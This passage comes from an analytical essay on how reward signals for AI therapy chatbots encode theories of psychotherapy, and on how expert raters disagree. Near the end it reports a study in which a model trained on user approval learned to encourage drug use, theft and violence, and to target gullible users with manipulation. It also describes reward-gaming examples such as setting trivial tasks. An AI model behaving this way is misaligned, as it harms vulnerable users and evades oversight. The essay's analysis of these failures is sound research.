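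Huang and colleagues also ran the judge on 133 sessions led by human clinicians, which other researchers had labelled as high or low in quality. It separated the two groups well, with average scores of 0.41 for the high-quality sessions and 0.13 for the low-quality ones. But the sessions were motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change, and the largest differences were in interpersonal effectiveness, understanding, collaboration and guided discovery. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the judge can recognise good counselling than that it can recognise good CBT.

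The good human sessions also average only 0.42 on the nine rewarded items, compared with 0.59 for the trained chatbot, and score 0.16 for agenda and 0.14 for homework. The gap is more likely to exist because the counsellors were not trying to do CBT than because a 4-billion-parameter model has surpassed skilled counsellors.

The weights also carry assumptions about how therapy works. Huang and colleagues weighted all nine items equally to keep the design simple, so a point for setting an agenda counts as much as a point for understanding the patient. Neither camp has evidence for that equivalence. Adding the scores also assumes that good homework can make up for poor understanding. Under the strong joint theory, the scarcer ingredient limits the benefit, so the reward would instead depend on the lowest score.

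The size of the safety penalty is harder to interpret. If the reward is a sum, as in the printed formula, one extra CTRS point on any item adds 0.17 and ignoring a crisis subtracts only 0.1. However, the caption to a graph of the training run describes the reward as an average, in which case the penalty would cancel more than five CTRS points. The average seems more likely, because Huang and colleagues report that doubling the penalty often made the reward negative early in training. With a sum, the untrained chatbot's reward would usually have stayed well above zero.

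Either way, the penalty made a large difference. The judge found violations at a rate of 0.13 for the chatbot trained with the penalty, 0.43 for the one trained without it, and 0.38 for the untrained one. Rewarding good CBT technique alone therefore made the chatbot slightly less safe than it was before training.

### Whose judgement the judge reproduces

The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the clinicians' scores, where 1 would mean that both put the conversations in the same order. The two clinicians' scores correlated at 0.58, so the judge agreed with the clinicians about as closely as they agreed with each other. Adding CBT jargon to the therapist's replies, from about 1.9 terms per session to 6.4, did not raise the judge's score. Two other language models that were not used in training also rated the trained chatbot higher.

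Both clinicians learned CBT partly through courses at the Beck Institute, which publishes the version of the CTRS they used. Their agreement shows that people trained in one school can recognise its methods, and the judge's agreement with them shows that a language model can too. Clinicians from other schools might rate the same conversations differently.

*Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can make this kind of judgement about real sessions. The models used a related CBT scale for patients with psychosis to score 102 sessions from a randomised trial, in which the same therapist delivered both CBT and supportive contact. Their scores distinguished the CBT sessions from the others. This is good evidence that such scores detect CBT, but it does not show that more CBT helps patients.

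Pillai and colleagues describe adherence as one of the strongest predictors of good outcomes, but the meta-analyses of fidelity found almost no link between the two. A developer who reads only the technical literature could easily assume the link exists.

### The two items left out

Huang and colleagues dropped two CTRS items from the reward because the two clinicians who rated the same 23 conversations did not agree well enough on them. The researchers measured agreement on each item with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha averaged 0.52 across the eleven items and was highest for pacing, at 0.72. The two dropped items were at or below the cut-off of 0.35. Alpha was 0.35 for the application of CBT techniques and 0.23 for guided discovery, in which the therapist's questions lead patients to their own conclusions.

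Such a rule is reasonable because when experts disagree about a score, part of the score is noise, and a chatbot can't learn much from noise. But an item can be hard to rate and still matter. Two people can easily agree on whether a therapist assigned homework (alpha for that item was 0.70), but they need much more judgement to decide whether a series of questions helped a patient discover something.

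The two excluded items are also among the closest to CBT's specific techniques. The reward is still a CBT reward, because it includes focus on key thoughts, strategy for change and homework, but it gives less weight to skilled use of the methods that, in CBT's theory, produce the benefit. The three relationship items now make up three of nine items instead of three of eleven. The reliability rule therefore shifted the reward slightly towards common factors, although nobody had decided that they mattered more.

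If a few of the 23 conversations had been different, the rule might have removed interpersonal effectiveness from the reward instead of guided discovery or CBT techniques. With so small a sample, the margin of error on alpha was 0.45 for guided discovery and 0.44 for CBT techniques. Interpersonal effectiveness stayed in with an alpha of 0.37, give or take 0.33. Guided discovery had a higher rank correlation than interpersonal effectiveness, 0.54 against 0.42, which means the clinicians ordered the conversations fairly similarly on guided discovery but disagreed about how high the scores should be.

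Huang and colleagues reply that the chatbot improved on both items anyway. They tested it with patients from two other simulators, which they had not used in training:

| Excluded item | First simulator, before and after training | Second simulator, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Guided discovery | 0.09 → 0.71 | 0.04 → 0.73 |
| Application of CBT techniques | 0.08 → 0.58 | 0.03 → 0.68 |

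These large gains suggest that the chatbot learned a general style of CBT rather than nine separate behaviors. But only the AI judge scored them, and there is no firm human standard for checking the judge because the clinicians disagreed about these same items. The judge also scores all the items in one reading, so a conversation that looks like good CBT overall may get higher marks on every item. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the gains do not solve the reliability problem.

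### Patients made from CBT's account of the mind

*Patient-Ψ* (Wang, Milani and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original 106 patient profiles as part of a tool for teaching CBT to human students. Two clinical psychologists wrote them, drawing on summaries of CBT sessions. Each profile follows a standard CBT diagram with eight parts: the person's history, core beliefs, the rules that follow from those beliefs, ways of coping, a triggering situation, automatic thoughts, emotions and behaviour. The core beliefs fall into three groups: beliefs that one is helpless, unlovable or worthless.

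TherapyGym instructs the simulated patient to let these beliefs shape its tone and reactions. So when the chatbot asks what thought went through the patient's mind, the profile already contains an answer. A real patient might not have one. Someone who panics on a train, for example, may feel her heart pounding before she thinks anything. Every profile lists automatic thoughts, but the diagram has no place to record how much the patient trusts this particular therapist.

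That design suits students, whose exercise is to work out the hidden diagram. It is riskier in a training environment, where the simulated patients may respond as CBT predicts only because they were built from CBT's theory. TherapyGym limits the problem by scoring what the therapist does rather than whether the patient gets better. The patients still make CBT easier to perform, because they always have key thoughts for the therapist to focus on. If a developer instead rewarded the simulated patient's recovery, the chatbot would learn what helps people who work the way CBT says they do. Its success would look like evidence for CBT, but that reasoning would be fully circular because the simulation already assumes CBT's theory.

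Researchers' checks show that these simulated patients talk believably and stay in character, but not that good and bad therapy would affect them as it affects real people. Wang, Milani and colleagues asked 20 mental health practitioners to compare their patients with ones GPT-4 played without a diagram. The practitioners found the patients with diagrams more realistic in their emotions, conversational style and unhelpful beliefs. One said that talking to the version without a diagram was almost like doing therapy with a therapist. In TherapyGym, a human annotator matched 40 conversations to the right profiles without a mistake.

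The chatbot's average on all eleven CTRS items also rose with the two other simulators, from 0.19 to 0.59 with one and from 0.16 to 0.62 with the other, so it had not merely learned the quirks of the patients it trained with. However, success still meant scoring well on the same CBT rubric.

### Rewarding how the patient feels

A developer who distrusts techniques could reward the patient's feelings instead. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) did this with a chatbot for general emotional support. Its simulated user has a personality, a goal and a hidden intention, and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply. The reward is the final score divided by 100. The chatbot is told that it is talking to a friend and should improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer.

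On a benchmark with the same kind of simulated users, the chatbot's score rose from 13.3 to 79.2. It praised users much more often and addressed their deeper feelings about eight times as often. It still rarely gave advice, but by the end its advice improved users' moods. On a scale from −5 for solving problems to +5 for empathy, the chatbot moved from −4.5 to about +4.

This reward resembles an outcome reward because it depends on how the user ends up feeling, but the user is a language model whose instructions and training determine what makes it feel better. The theory of therapy is therefore built into the simulated user instead of the rubric. When Wang, Ma and colleagues made the users more reserved and less willing to accept the chatbot's suggestions, the version of the chatbot that reasons before replying still gained in empathy during training but became worse at offering solutions,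 because it rarely reached a point in the conversation where solutions were welcome.

Feeling better at the end of a chat is also a different goal from recovery. Exposure therapy can make patients feel worse during a session, so this reward would discourage it unless the simulated user could look ahead. The reward doesn't match Wampold's theory very well either, because he thinks patients also need a convincing explanation and a plan.

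*When Clients Stop Following* (2026) describes a reward that adds some of that structure. The chatbot earns points when the client's emotion score rises and when it moves the client to the next stage of counselling. It earns more for moving forward if the client already feels good, and loses points for straying from the process. This is close to the integrative view that a good relationship creates the conditions for technique to work.

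Another possible reward is the therapeutic alliance, the common factor with the most research behind it. In *CARE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict how clients would rate the alliance. They used 793 text sessions between counsellors and 82 clients of a Chinese counselling platform, who filled in an alliance questionnaire after each session. The counsellors' ratings correlated with their clients' at only .22 to .30, and the correlations for the model's predictions were more than 70% higher.

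Li and colleagues present CARE as an aid for counsellors, not as a reward. Using it as a reward would mean assuming that a better alliance causes recovery, and that clients would rate a chatbot the same way they rated a human counsellor who typed the same words.

### Rewarding other schools' methods

Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) grew out of CBT but tries to change how people relate to painful thoughts rather than remove them. For *The Thinking Therapist*, Tahir (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to deliver ACT. He had a larger model write 100 therapy transcripts, rated them himself for fidelity to ACT and for empathy, and kept the best 50. The most successful training method made preferred replies more likely than rejected ones. Across 150 simulated sessions, it raised the average ACT fidelity score from about 26 or 27 to 29.5, with a smaller gain in empathy. Tahir also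 considered using an AI judge's scores as the reward, as TherapyGym does, but gave up after training repeatedly failed.

Tahir's results suggest that common and specific factors are hard to reward separately. The judge's empathy scores correlated with its scores for three aspects of ACT fidelity at .84 to .87. Good ACT may come across as empathic, but Tahir notes that using one model to rate both may have inflated the correlation. If a judge's scores barely distinguish warmth from technique, changing their weights in the reward will make little difference.

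*MIThinker* (2026) applies the same approach to motivational interviewing. Its model writes down a thought before each reply and is rewarded for using the right format, for matching a reference thought about the client's state of mind and the strategy to use, and for being rated reasonable by a separate reward model. The paper states that, unlike in ordinary problem-solving, there is no correct answer for each turn. Training uses the reference thought instead, so what counts as correct depends on the theory.

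In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) wrote seven professional principles with professors of social work and psychiatry. Four are basic requirements: empathy, relevance, clarity and avoiding harm. The other three, which the paper calls client-centred, are helping clients explore their feelings, supporting their autonomy, and fitting the reply to how ready they are to change. None of the seven gives credit for exposure or for testing a thought against the facts, even though professional principles can seem more neutral than a school's rating scale.

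The resulting dataset, PsychoCounsel-Preference, contains more than 34,000 training pairs of replies. GPT-4o marked the better reply in each pair by applying the principles that professionals wrote. Two therapists checked 200 pairs and agreed with its choices 88.5% of the time on average. The pairs were fairly easy to judge, because the dataset includes only those whose average scores differed by at least one point out of five. Reward models trained on these pairs picked the marked reply in about 98% of new pairs, which means they had learned very well how GPT-4o applied the principles.

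### Testing the reward models

Developers can also test a reward model before they use it. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 118 CBT cases of six sessions each. The reward model has to prefer the counsellor's original reply to replies that language models wrote to be subtly faulty. The faults come from 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients have reported, such as a therapist who doesn't listen or a treatment that doesn't fit. Three CBT practitioners who checked 200 pairs chose the original reply 86%, 92% and 94% of the time.

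The benchmark's right answers come from CBT, but just over half of the faults in its paired comparisons involve a therapist's misbehaviour or a poor relationship. A reward model could get many of these comparisons right by detecting coldness, even if it had learned nothing about CBT. The benchmark also never pairs a CBT reply with a good reply from another school, so it can't show whether a reward model undervalues good therapy of other kinds.

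| System | What earns a high score | Theory it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| TherapyGym | Nine CBT skills, with a penalty for unsafe replies | CBT done well helps patients; a third of the items are common factors |
| RLVER | A simulated user's mood at the end of the chat | Feeling understood is the benefit |
| *When Clients Stop Following* | Better mood and progress through the stages of counselling | Technique works best once the client feels good |
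| CARE, if used as a reward | Clients' predicted ratings of the alliance | The alliance causes recovery |
| Tahir's model | Replies in the style of the best-rated ACT transcripts | Accepting thoughts helps more than fighting them |
| *MIThinker* | Thoughts that match a reference on strategy and the client's state of mind | Motivational interviewing |
| PsychoCounsel-Preference | Seven principles, as GPT-4o applies them | Client-centred counselling |
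| PRMB, a test of reward models | Preferring the original CBT reply to a faulty one | CBT defines good replies; clients' bad experiences define poor ones |

Suppose the woman who panics on trains tells a chatbot that she will faint if she gets on one. TherapyGym's CBT-based reward would favour asking how often she has fainted and planning a short journey as homework. A reward for mood would favour comforting her. A reward for motivational interviewing would favour asking what she would gain from being able to travel, and one for ACT would favour helping her notice the thought and board the train anyway. A CBT rater might mark the ACT reply down for leaving her prediction unexamined, and an ACT rater might object that the CBT reply argues with the thought.

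## What does a model learn from experts who hold different theories?

If a CBT rater and an ACT rater mark down each other's preferred replies, developers who train one reward model on both sets of marks will get a model that neither rater intended. Although TherapyGym's two clinicians had learned CBT partly at the same institute, they disagreed too much on two CTRS items for Huang and colleagues to use those items. Raters with less in common could disagree far more.

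### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health problems. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors: severity of potential harm, likelihood of harm, correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy, practical next steps, and boundaries (how clearly the chatbot states its limits and refers people to professionals). They first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice answers and discussing where they differed. They then worked alone, without knowing which model had written each answer.

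The researchers measured inter-rater reliability, the extent to which independent raters give the same scores to the same material, with a statistic called the intraclass correlation. Scores vary partly because some answers are better than others, partly because some raters are stricter, and partly because raters like different things or make slips. The coefficient is the share of the variation that comes from the answers themselves:

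reliability = variation between answers ÷ (variation between answers + variation between raters + everything else)

The reliability coefficient is 1 if the raters always give an answer the same score, and 0 if their scores have no shared pattern. Researchers commonly call values below 0.40 poor. For a single psychiatrist's ratings, the coefficient ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. With all the factors pooled, it was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the answers.

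Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the reliability to 0.223 for boundaries and 0.556 for active listening. By the standard formula, averaging scores from about 42 psychiatrists would raise it to 0.80 for boundaries. But that average would precisely measure only what psychiatrists think, and they could still be wrong about what helps.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers to people with hallucinations, suicidal thoughts, self-harm or delusions. Their scores deviated by about 0.60 points on average for hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference is modest, but a chatbot's mistakes are most dangerous in the conversations where the psychiatrists disagreed most.

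### Safety, engagement and culture

In interviews afterwards, the three psychiatrists described different ideas of a good answer. Psychiatrist A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed one that avoided active harm even if it did little good. B cared most about empathy and practical steps, because a safe but cold answer might make someone close the chat and never try again. C wanted answers to take account of the user's culture and expected the chatbot to state its limits outright.

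These outlooks don't match the two camps in the dispute over psychotherapy. All three psychiatrists practised CBT among other therapies, and B prioritised both a common factor and something closer to technique. Experts can evidently have different working theories of what helps without belonging to rival schools.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is about norms and that better measurement can't resolve it. In their view, longer discussion might only make the psychiatrists conform, and settling on one answer would force someone to give up a defensible clinical philosophy.

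The interviews only partly support this. B predicts that cold answers drive people away, and a developer could check that by counting how many people come back. C predicts that an answer can work in one community and fail in another. A's focus on avoiding harm is closer to a value, but even A worried that a reassuring answer might delay treatment for years. Causal beliefs like these can be false even when they are coherent, firmly held and based on long experience.

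Three psychiatrists trained in the United States are also too few to show how common each outlook is, and explanations given after scoring may not be the real reasons for a score. C's profile is particularly uncertain. On Jafari and colleagues' rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores on the two harm factors mean that C either thought the answers safer than A and B did or used the scale backwards. Jafari and colleagues instead interpret these scores as a sign that C saw more danger than the others did.

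### Averaging a 4 and a 2

Psychiatrist A gave 170 of the answers a 4 for boundaries, and C gave 163 of those a 2. On the rubric, a 4 means that the chatbot states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed, while a 2 means that it gives no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. Averaging the two scores gives a 3, which means a partial disclaimer with slightly over-directive advice, but neither psychiatrist had found that in the answer. A was satisfied if the chatbot didn't claim to be giving therapy and suggested professional help, while C wanted an explicit reminder that it was an AI and not a professional. B's boundaries scores averaged about 3.5, so including them would not move the typical average far from 3.

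The two psychiatrists were less opposed than these numbers suggest. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, so C would have given a 2 to about 157 of the 170 answers that A scored 4 even if the two sets of scores had been unrelated. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203 for boundaries, but a constant difference in strictness can make alpha negative by itself. The negative value therefore does not establish what Jafari and colleagues infer from it, that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. The intraclass correlation was slightly above zero, which suggests that the psychiatrists put the answers in a slightly similar order.

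The effect of such averages on a chatbot depends on how developers use them. A safety filter that blocks any answer scoring below 3.5 would block answers that A considered good. Reinforcement learning depends mainly on which answers score higher than others. A rater who gives nearly everything a 2 hardly affects that order, so the averages would rank most answers as A and B did.

C's influence would come from the 28 answers that C did not give a 2, which averaged about 3.6. If those were the answers with an explicit reminder, as C's interview suggests, a chatbot could raise its reward by adding the reminder to every reply. Expert A thought the reminder unnecessary, and B might worry that repeating it would put people off. The chatbot would then have learned a mixture of habits that none of the three experts recommended.

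### Pooled comparisons

Many developers collect comparisons instead of scores. Comparisons remove differences in strictness, since a strict rater and a lenient one can choose the same reply, but they don't record how much better the chosen reply seemed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns from comparisons when the data leave out something that influenced the raters, which they call hidden context. A rater's theory of therapy is an example, because the training data normally contain only the conversation, the replies and the choice.

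They proved that the standard training method then ranks replies by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by how often, on average, raters prefer it to each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of replies is equally likely to appear.

One of their numerical examples, adapted here to the woman who panics on trains, shows how this can go wrong. Ten raters consider three possible replies, and their theories lead them to expect different benefits:

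| Reply | Benefit the raters expect | Average benefit | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a short train journey | 10 (six raters) or 0 (four raters) | 6 | 60% |
| Sympathise and explain what panic is | 3 (nine raters) or 1 (one of the four who expect nothing from the journey) | 2.8 | 65% |
| Give general relaxation tips | 2 (all ten) | 2 | 25% |

The journey beats each of the other replies 60% of the time. Sympathy beats the journey only 40% of the time but beats the tips 90%, for an average of 65%. The reward model therefore ranks sympathy first, although most raters prefer the journey and the journey's average expected benefit is more than twice as high.

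If the developers had left out the relaxation tips, the journey would have beaten sympathy by 60% to 40%. Including a reply that only one rater in ten thought best can therefore change which theory of therapy the chatbot learns. Raters who understood the rule could also exploit it. If the six who favour the journey pretended to prefer the tips to sympathy, sympathy's average would fall to 35% and the journey would come first.

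Comparisons sometimes don't show whether raters, on average, expect a response to help. Suppose half the raters think a challenging question would improve a patient's condition by 3 points, and the other half think it would worsen it by 1. On average, they expect a gain of 1. If the two halves instead expect a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, the average is a loss of 1. In both cases, half the raters prefer asking the question to leaving it out, so the comparisons are identical and no training method can use them to tell the two cases apart.

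Asking raters how much benefit they expect would solve that problem, but not the underlying one. If the six who believe in the journey are wrong, its real benefit is 0, however many raters share their belief. The number of raters who hold a theory depends on whom the developers hired, so it doesn't settle how much weight the theory deserves.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a partial remedy, in which the reward model estimates a range of scores for each reply instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that raters were judging by different standards. They tried it on comparisons in which raters had judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, with no record of which. A standard reward model trained on this mixture gave the higher score to the harmful reply in 25% of 187 pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A model that estimated ranges did so in 13% of them when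 the researchers used the bottom of each range as the reply's score. It was almost as good as the standard model at recognising helpful replies, at 66% compared with 68%. The improvement depended on using the bottom of the range, because the same model gave the higher score to the harmful reply in 32% of the pairs when they used the average.

This method can identify a reply as contested, but it doesn't record who objected or why. Jafari and colleagues recommend methods that keep each rater's judgements separate, such as jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. In jury learning, a model learns to predict each rater's judgements, and the developers choose whose predicted judgements to count. Jafari and colleagues also suggest that experts state their clinical outlook before rating. Developers would then know whose theory they were rewarding, though they would still have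 to choose one theory or find a way to combine several.

### Narrower questions, closer agreement

Clinicians seem to agree more about what a reply contains than about how good it is. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians rated how concerning individual chatbot replies were, and single-rater reliability was 0.31, close to what Jafari and colleagues found. The ten clinicians in *SAFE-Teen* (2026) had two calibration sessions and still struggled to agree on the right balance in approaches to safety.

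Raters can agree much more when the questions are narrower. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) studied answers to users with psychosis, one of the areas where the three psychiatrists disagreed most. Two raters answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 answers, such as whether it validated a delusion or failed to suggest professional help. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

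However, neither rater had clinical training. The disputable judgements were already built into the questions, which psychologists and psychiatrists had helped to develop. For example, one question counts challenging a delusion as a fault, on the grounds that it is unlikely to help and may lead the person to look for reasons to believe the delusion. That is a causal claim, yet Reese and colleagues also cite guidelines recommending that clinicians encourage patients to re-evaluate such beliefs. Two people can agree that an answer challenged a delusion without having an opinion on whether it should have. Like the agreement between TherapyGym's clinicians, the 0.80 shows only that raters can apply a theory consistently.

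Trained clinicians can reach similar agreement when judging suicide risk. VERA-MH is an open-source test of how safely chatbots respond to suicidal users. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial in which 15 clinicians gave matching ratings only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the aspect they were rating. In a later trial, described in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. The two trials used different conversations, so a better procedure may not explain all of the improvement.

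Some high agreement rates are less informative than they seem. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026), three licensed clinicians rated 267 AI replies on seven dimensions and agreed 96% of the time on whether a reply was adequate. That rate is not corrected for chance. If each clinician had called a random 99% of the replies adequate, all three would still have agreed about 97% of the time.

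Figures for near-agreement can also hide a consistent difference between raters. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) had two experts score chatbots' replies to people in crisis on a five-point scale. Their scores were within one point of each other 95.3% of the time, but one expert was clearly stricter, giving the lower score in 33.2% of cases and the higher score in only 6.8%.

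### Telling noise, values and causal theories apart

Averaging scores makes sense if raters are merely inconsistent, but it can't settle a dispute about causes or values. Ordinary ratings don't show which kind of dispute the raters are having.

Suppose a chatbot urges a suicidal user to ring a crisis line, and raters score the reply like this:

score = 10 × (chance that the user rings) − weight × (chance that the user closes the chat)

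All three raters in this invented example expect 40% of users to ring, but they differ in other ways:

- The first rater expects 20% to close the chat and gives that a weight of 10, so the score is 4 − 2 = 2.
- The second expects 50% to close the chat and also uses a weight of 10, so the score is 4 − 5 = −1.
- The third expects 20% to close the chat but thinks losing contact is worse, and uses a weight of 25, so the score is 4 − 5 = −1.

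The second and third raters give the same score for different reasons, and collecting more scores for this reply would never reveal the difference. If a trial showed that 20% of users close the chat, the second rater should raise the score to 2, while the third would have no reason to change it.

Developers could find the source of a disagreement by collecting more information from each rater:

| What developers do | Result | Likely source of the disagreement |
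|---|---|---|
| Ask raters to score some replies again weeks later | Raters differ from their own earlier scores as much as from each other | Noise |
| Compare the order of the replies as well as their scores | The order is similar but the scores are not | Strictness |
| Describe the patient in detail | Disagreement shrinks | Raters had imagined different patients |
| Ask how many of 100 such patients would seek help, come back or harm themselves | Forecasts differ | Causal theories |
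| State the results of two replies and ask which is better | Choices differ although everyone has the same facts | Values |

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) shows how to test whether one rater is stricter than another. It reports two intraclass correlations, one that ignores differences in the general level of scores and one that counts them. When GPT-4o judged the empathy of other chatbots, the first correlation with human experts was 0.84 and the second was 0.29, because GPT-4o ranked the chatbots much as the experts did but scored them about 0.8 points higher. The same two statistics would work for comparing clinicians with each other.

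Developers can also use the last two rows of the table to estimate how much of a disagreement comes from causal theories. They can estimate each rater's weights from the choices between stated results, then recalculate everyone's scores using one shared set of forecasts. In the crisis-line example, a shared forecast that 20% will close the chat gives the first two raters a score of 2 and the third a score of −1. The first two had disagreed because of their causal theories, and the third still differs from them because of values.

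Raters' values won't separate perfectly from their forecasts. A rater who dislikes disclaimers on principle may also forecast that they do harm, so developers should check forecasts against what happens to real users. A rater who refuses to change a score after a trial may be acting on values, but may also distrust the trial.

Jafari and colleagues' ratings allow only one of these checks, the comparison of orders. Each psychiatrist scored each answer once, and none gave forecasts. They had only a short message to read, and B pointed out that two raters might imagine different people behind it. C's nearly constant score suggests that much of the disagreement about boundaries was about where to set the standard. C might set it high because C thinks users have a right to the reminder, or because C expects it to prevent harm. It would help to ask whether C would still want the reminder if a trial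 showed that it made nobody safer.

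## What goes wrong when the rewarded theory is wrong or incomplete?

Even if developers find out which causal theory each rater holds, they may reward a theory that is false, or one that is true but leaves out something patients need. Training raises the reward in both cases, but the effects on patients differ.

### Ten units on alliance

In the ten-unit model, an AI therapist divides its effort between alliance and technique. If developers reward alliance alone, every unit that moves from technique to alliance raises the reward, so training keeps moving them until all ten are there. The table follows a chatbot that starts with only 2 units on alliance:

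| Units on alliance | Benefit if the common-factors theory is true | Benefit if the specific-factors theory is true | Benefit if the joint theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0 | 0 |

If the common-factors theory is true, the patient's benefit grows at every step and ends at √10, or about 3.16. If the specific-factors theory is true, the reward is wrong and every step makes the therapy worse. If the joint theory is true, the reward is incomplete, and the benefit rises until the effort is evenly split and then falls to 0. In that case, developers who checked on patients early in training would see them improving and might conclude that only alliance mattered.

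Rewarding technique alone has the opposite result. It yields 3.16 if the specific-factors theory is true and 0 if either of the others is.

The formulas give zero credit to a therapist who completely lacks one ingredient, which is too harsh. Wampold, for instance, thinks empathy alone does patients some good. So the direction of each change is more believable than its size.

### When a reward leaves something out

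Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete reward is bound to end badly. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and an AI system gets a reward that depends on only some of them. They make these assumptions:

- The person's utility, a number for how good the situation is for them, rises whenever any attribute rises.
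- Every attribute uses up limited resources, so beyond some point the system can raise one only by lowering another.
- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The reward rises with every attribute it includes, and nobody changes it.
- The system pushes the reward as high as it can go.

They first prove that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its minimum. Otherwise the system could lower a missing attribute further, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, and score higher.

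That need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the condition under which it is a disaster. For any level of utility, however low, there is a set of possible situations that are at least that good for the person. The condition is that, whatever the level, no attribute can rise or fall without limit inside that set. If this holds, every incomplete reward eventually pushes utility down to the chosen level or below, provided that a missing attribute has a low enough minimum. This happens because the reward is limited within the set, and the system can exceed that limit by sacrificing enough of the missing attribute. Conversely, if the condition fails, at least one incomplete reward avoids this outcome.

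The condition holds, for example, when utility and resource use are both sums with a separate term for each attribute, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

Some of these assumptions fit therapy well. Any practical reward is incomplete. TherapyGym's nine items, for instance, don't cover whether patients see their friends or would go to a doctor. Sessions are also short, so time spent on homework can't be spent listening.

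But the trade-off may not apply at first, because a poor chatbot can improve at many things at once. TherapyGym's chatbot improved even on the two skills that its reward left out. Training also stops well short of the theoretical limit, and the TherapyGym chatbot's skill scores were still far from the maximum when its training ended. Developers can also revise the reward during training, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can leave the person better off.

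The assumption that more is always better is doubtful in therapy, since Barber and colleagues found the best outcomes at medium adherence in one study. Too much of a rewarded ingredient could therefore do harm by itself.

The theorem's worst case also depends on how low the missing attributes can go. Effort on technique cannot fall below zero, so patients in the ten-unit model get no benefit but are not harmed. Other attributes can fall low enough to cause harm. For example, a chatbot could discourage a patient from seeing friends or from taking medication that was working.

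Adding the missing goal to the reward doesn't always solve the problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a system can go badly wrong if its reward treats a means even slightly as an end. Suppose a chatbot earns 100 points when a patient recovers and 5 points for every week in which the patient reports a good alliance. A patient who reports a good alliance every week earns it 150 points by recovering and leaving after ten weeks, but 780 by staying for three years without recovering.

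### Four ways a proxy fails

A Goodhart effect occurs when the link between an optimised proxy and its goal weakens or reverses. The term comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four kinds in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

Regressional effects come from random error. If developers test 50 versions of a therapy chatbot and keep the one whose patients improved most, part of its lead is luck, and its next patients will probably improve less. The less reliable the proxy, the larger the expected drop. In Jafari and colleagues' study, a single psychiatrist's scores had a reliability of about 0.27. If one psychiatrist rates a reply a full point above average, the best estimate is that psychiatrists in general would rate it only about 0.27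 points above average. The reply is still probably better than average, so regressional effects alone make a reward less useful but not harmful.

Extremal effects appear when optimisation pushes a proxy beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. Patients might do better with therapists who make five sympathetic remarks in a session than with those who make one. A chatbot that learned from this pattern could make fifty, but the pattern is no evidence of what fifty would do.

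Causal Goodhart effects occur when a system raises the proxy without advancing the goal. Suppose patients who do their homework tend to recover because motivated patients do both. A chatbot rewarded for completed homework can set trivial tasks, which everyone completes without getting better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example in which informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Training against that model then produces longer answers that are no better.

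Adversarial effects require another agent whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the proxy. The chatbot can be that agent, because training gives it the goal of a high score. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on the approval of simulated users, some of whom described harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. At first the model gave almost entirely unproblematic advice, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use, theft and violence in users who rewarded encouragement.

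In another version of the experiment, only a minority of users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from the information it had about them and gave the harmful advice only to them. The model often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Using an AI judge to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

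All these users were language models, and Williams and colleagues decided in advance that the gullible ones would reward encouragement. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many real patients would do so, but it suggests that a few could be enough.

### One correlation, three causal diagrams

A diagram of causes makes it easier to see when a chatbot can raise a proxy without helping anyone. Each arrow below means "affects":

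- **Alliance causes recovery:** chatbot's behaviour → alliance → recovery
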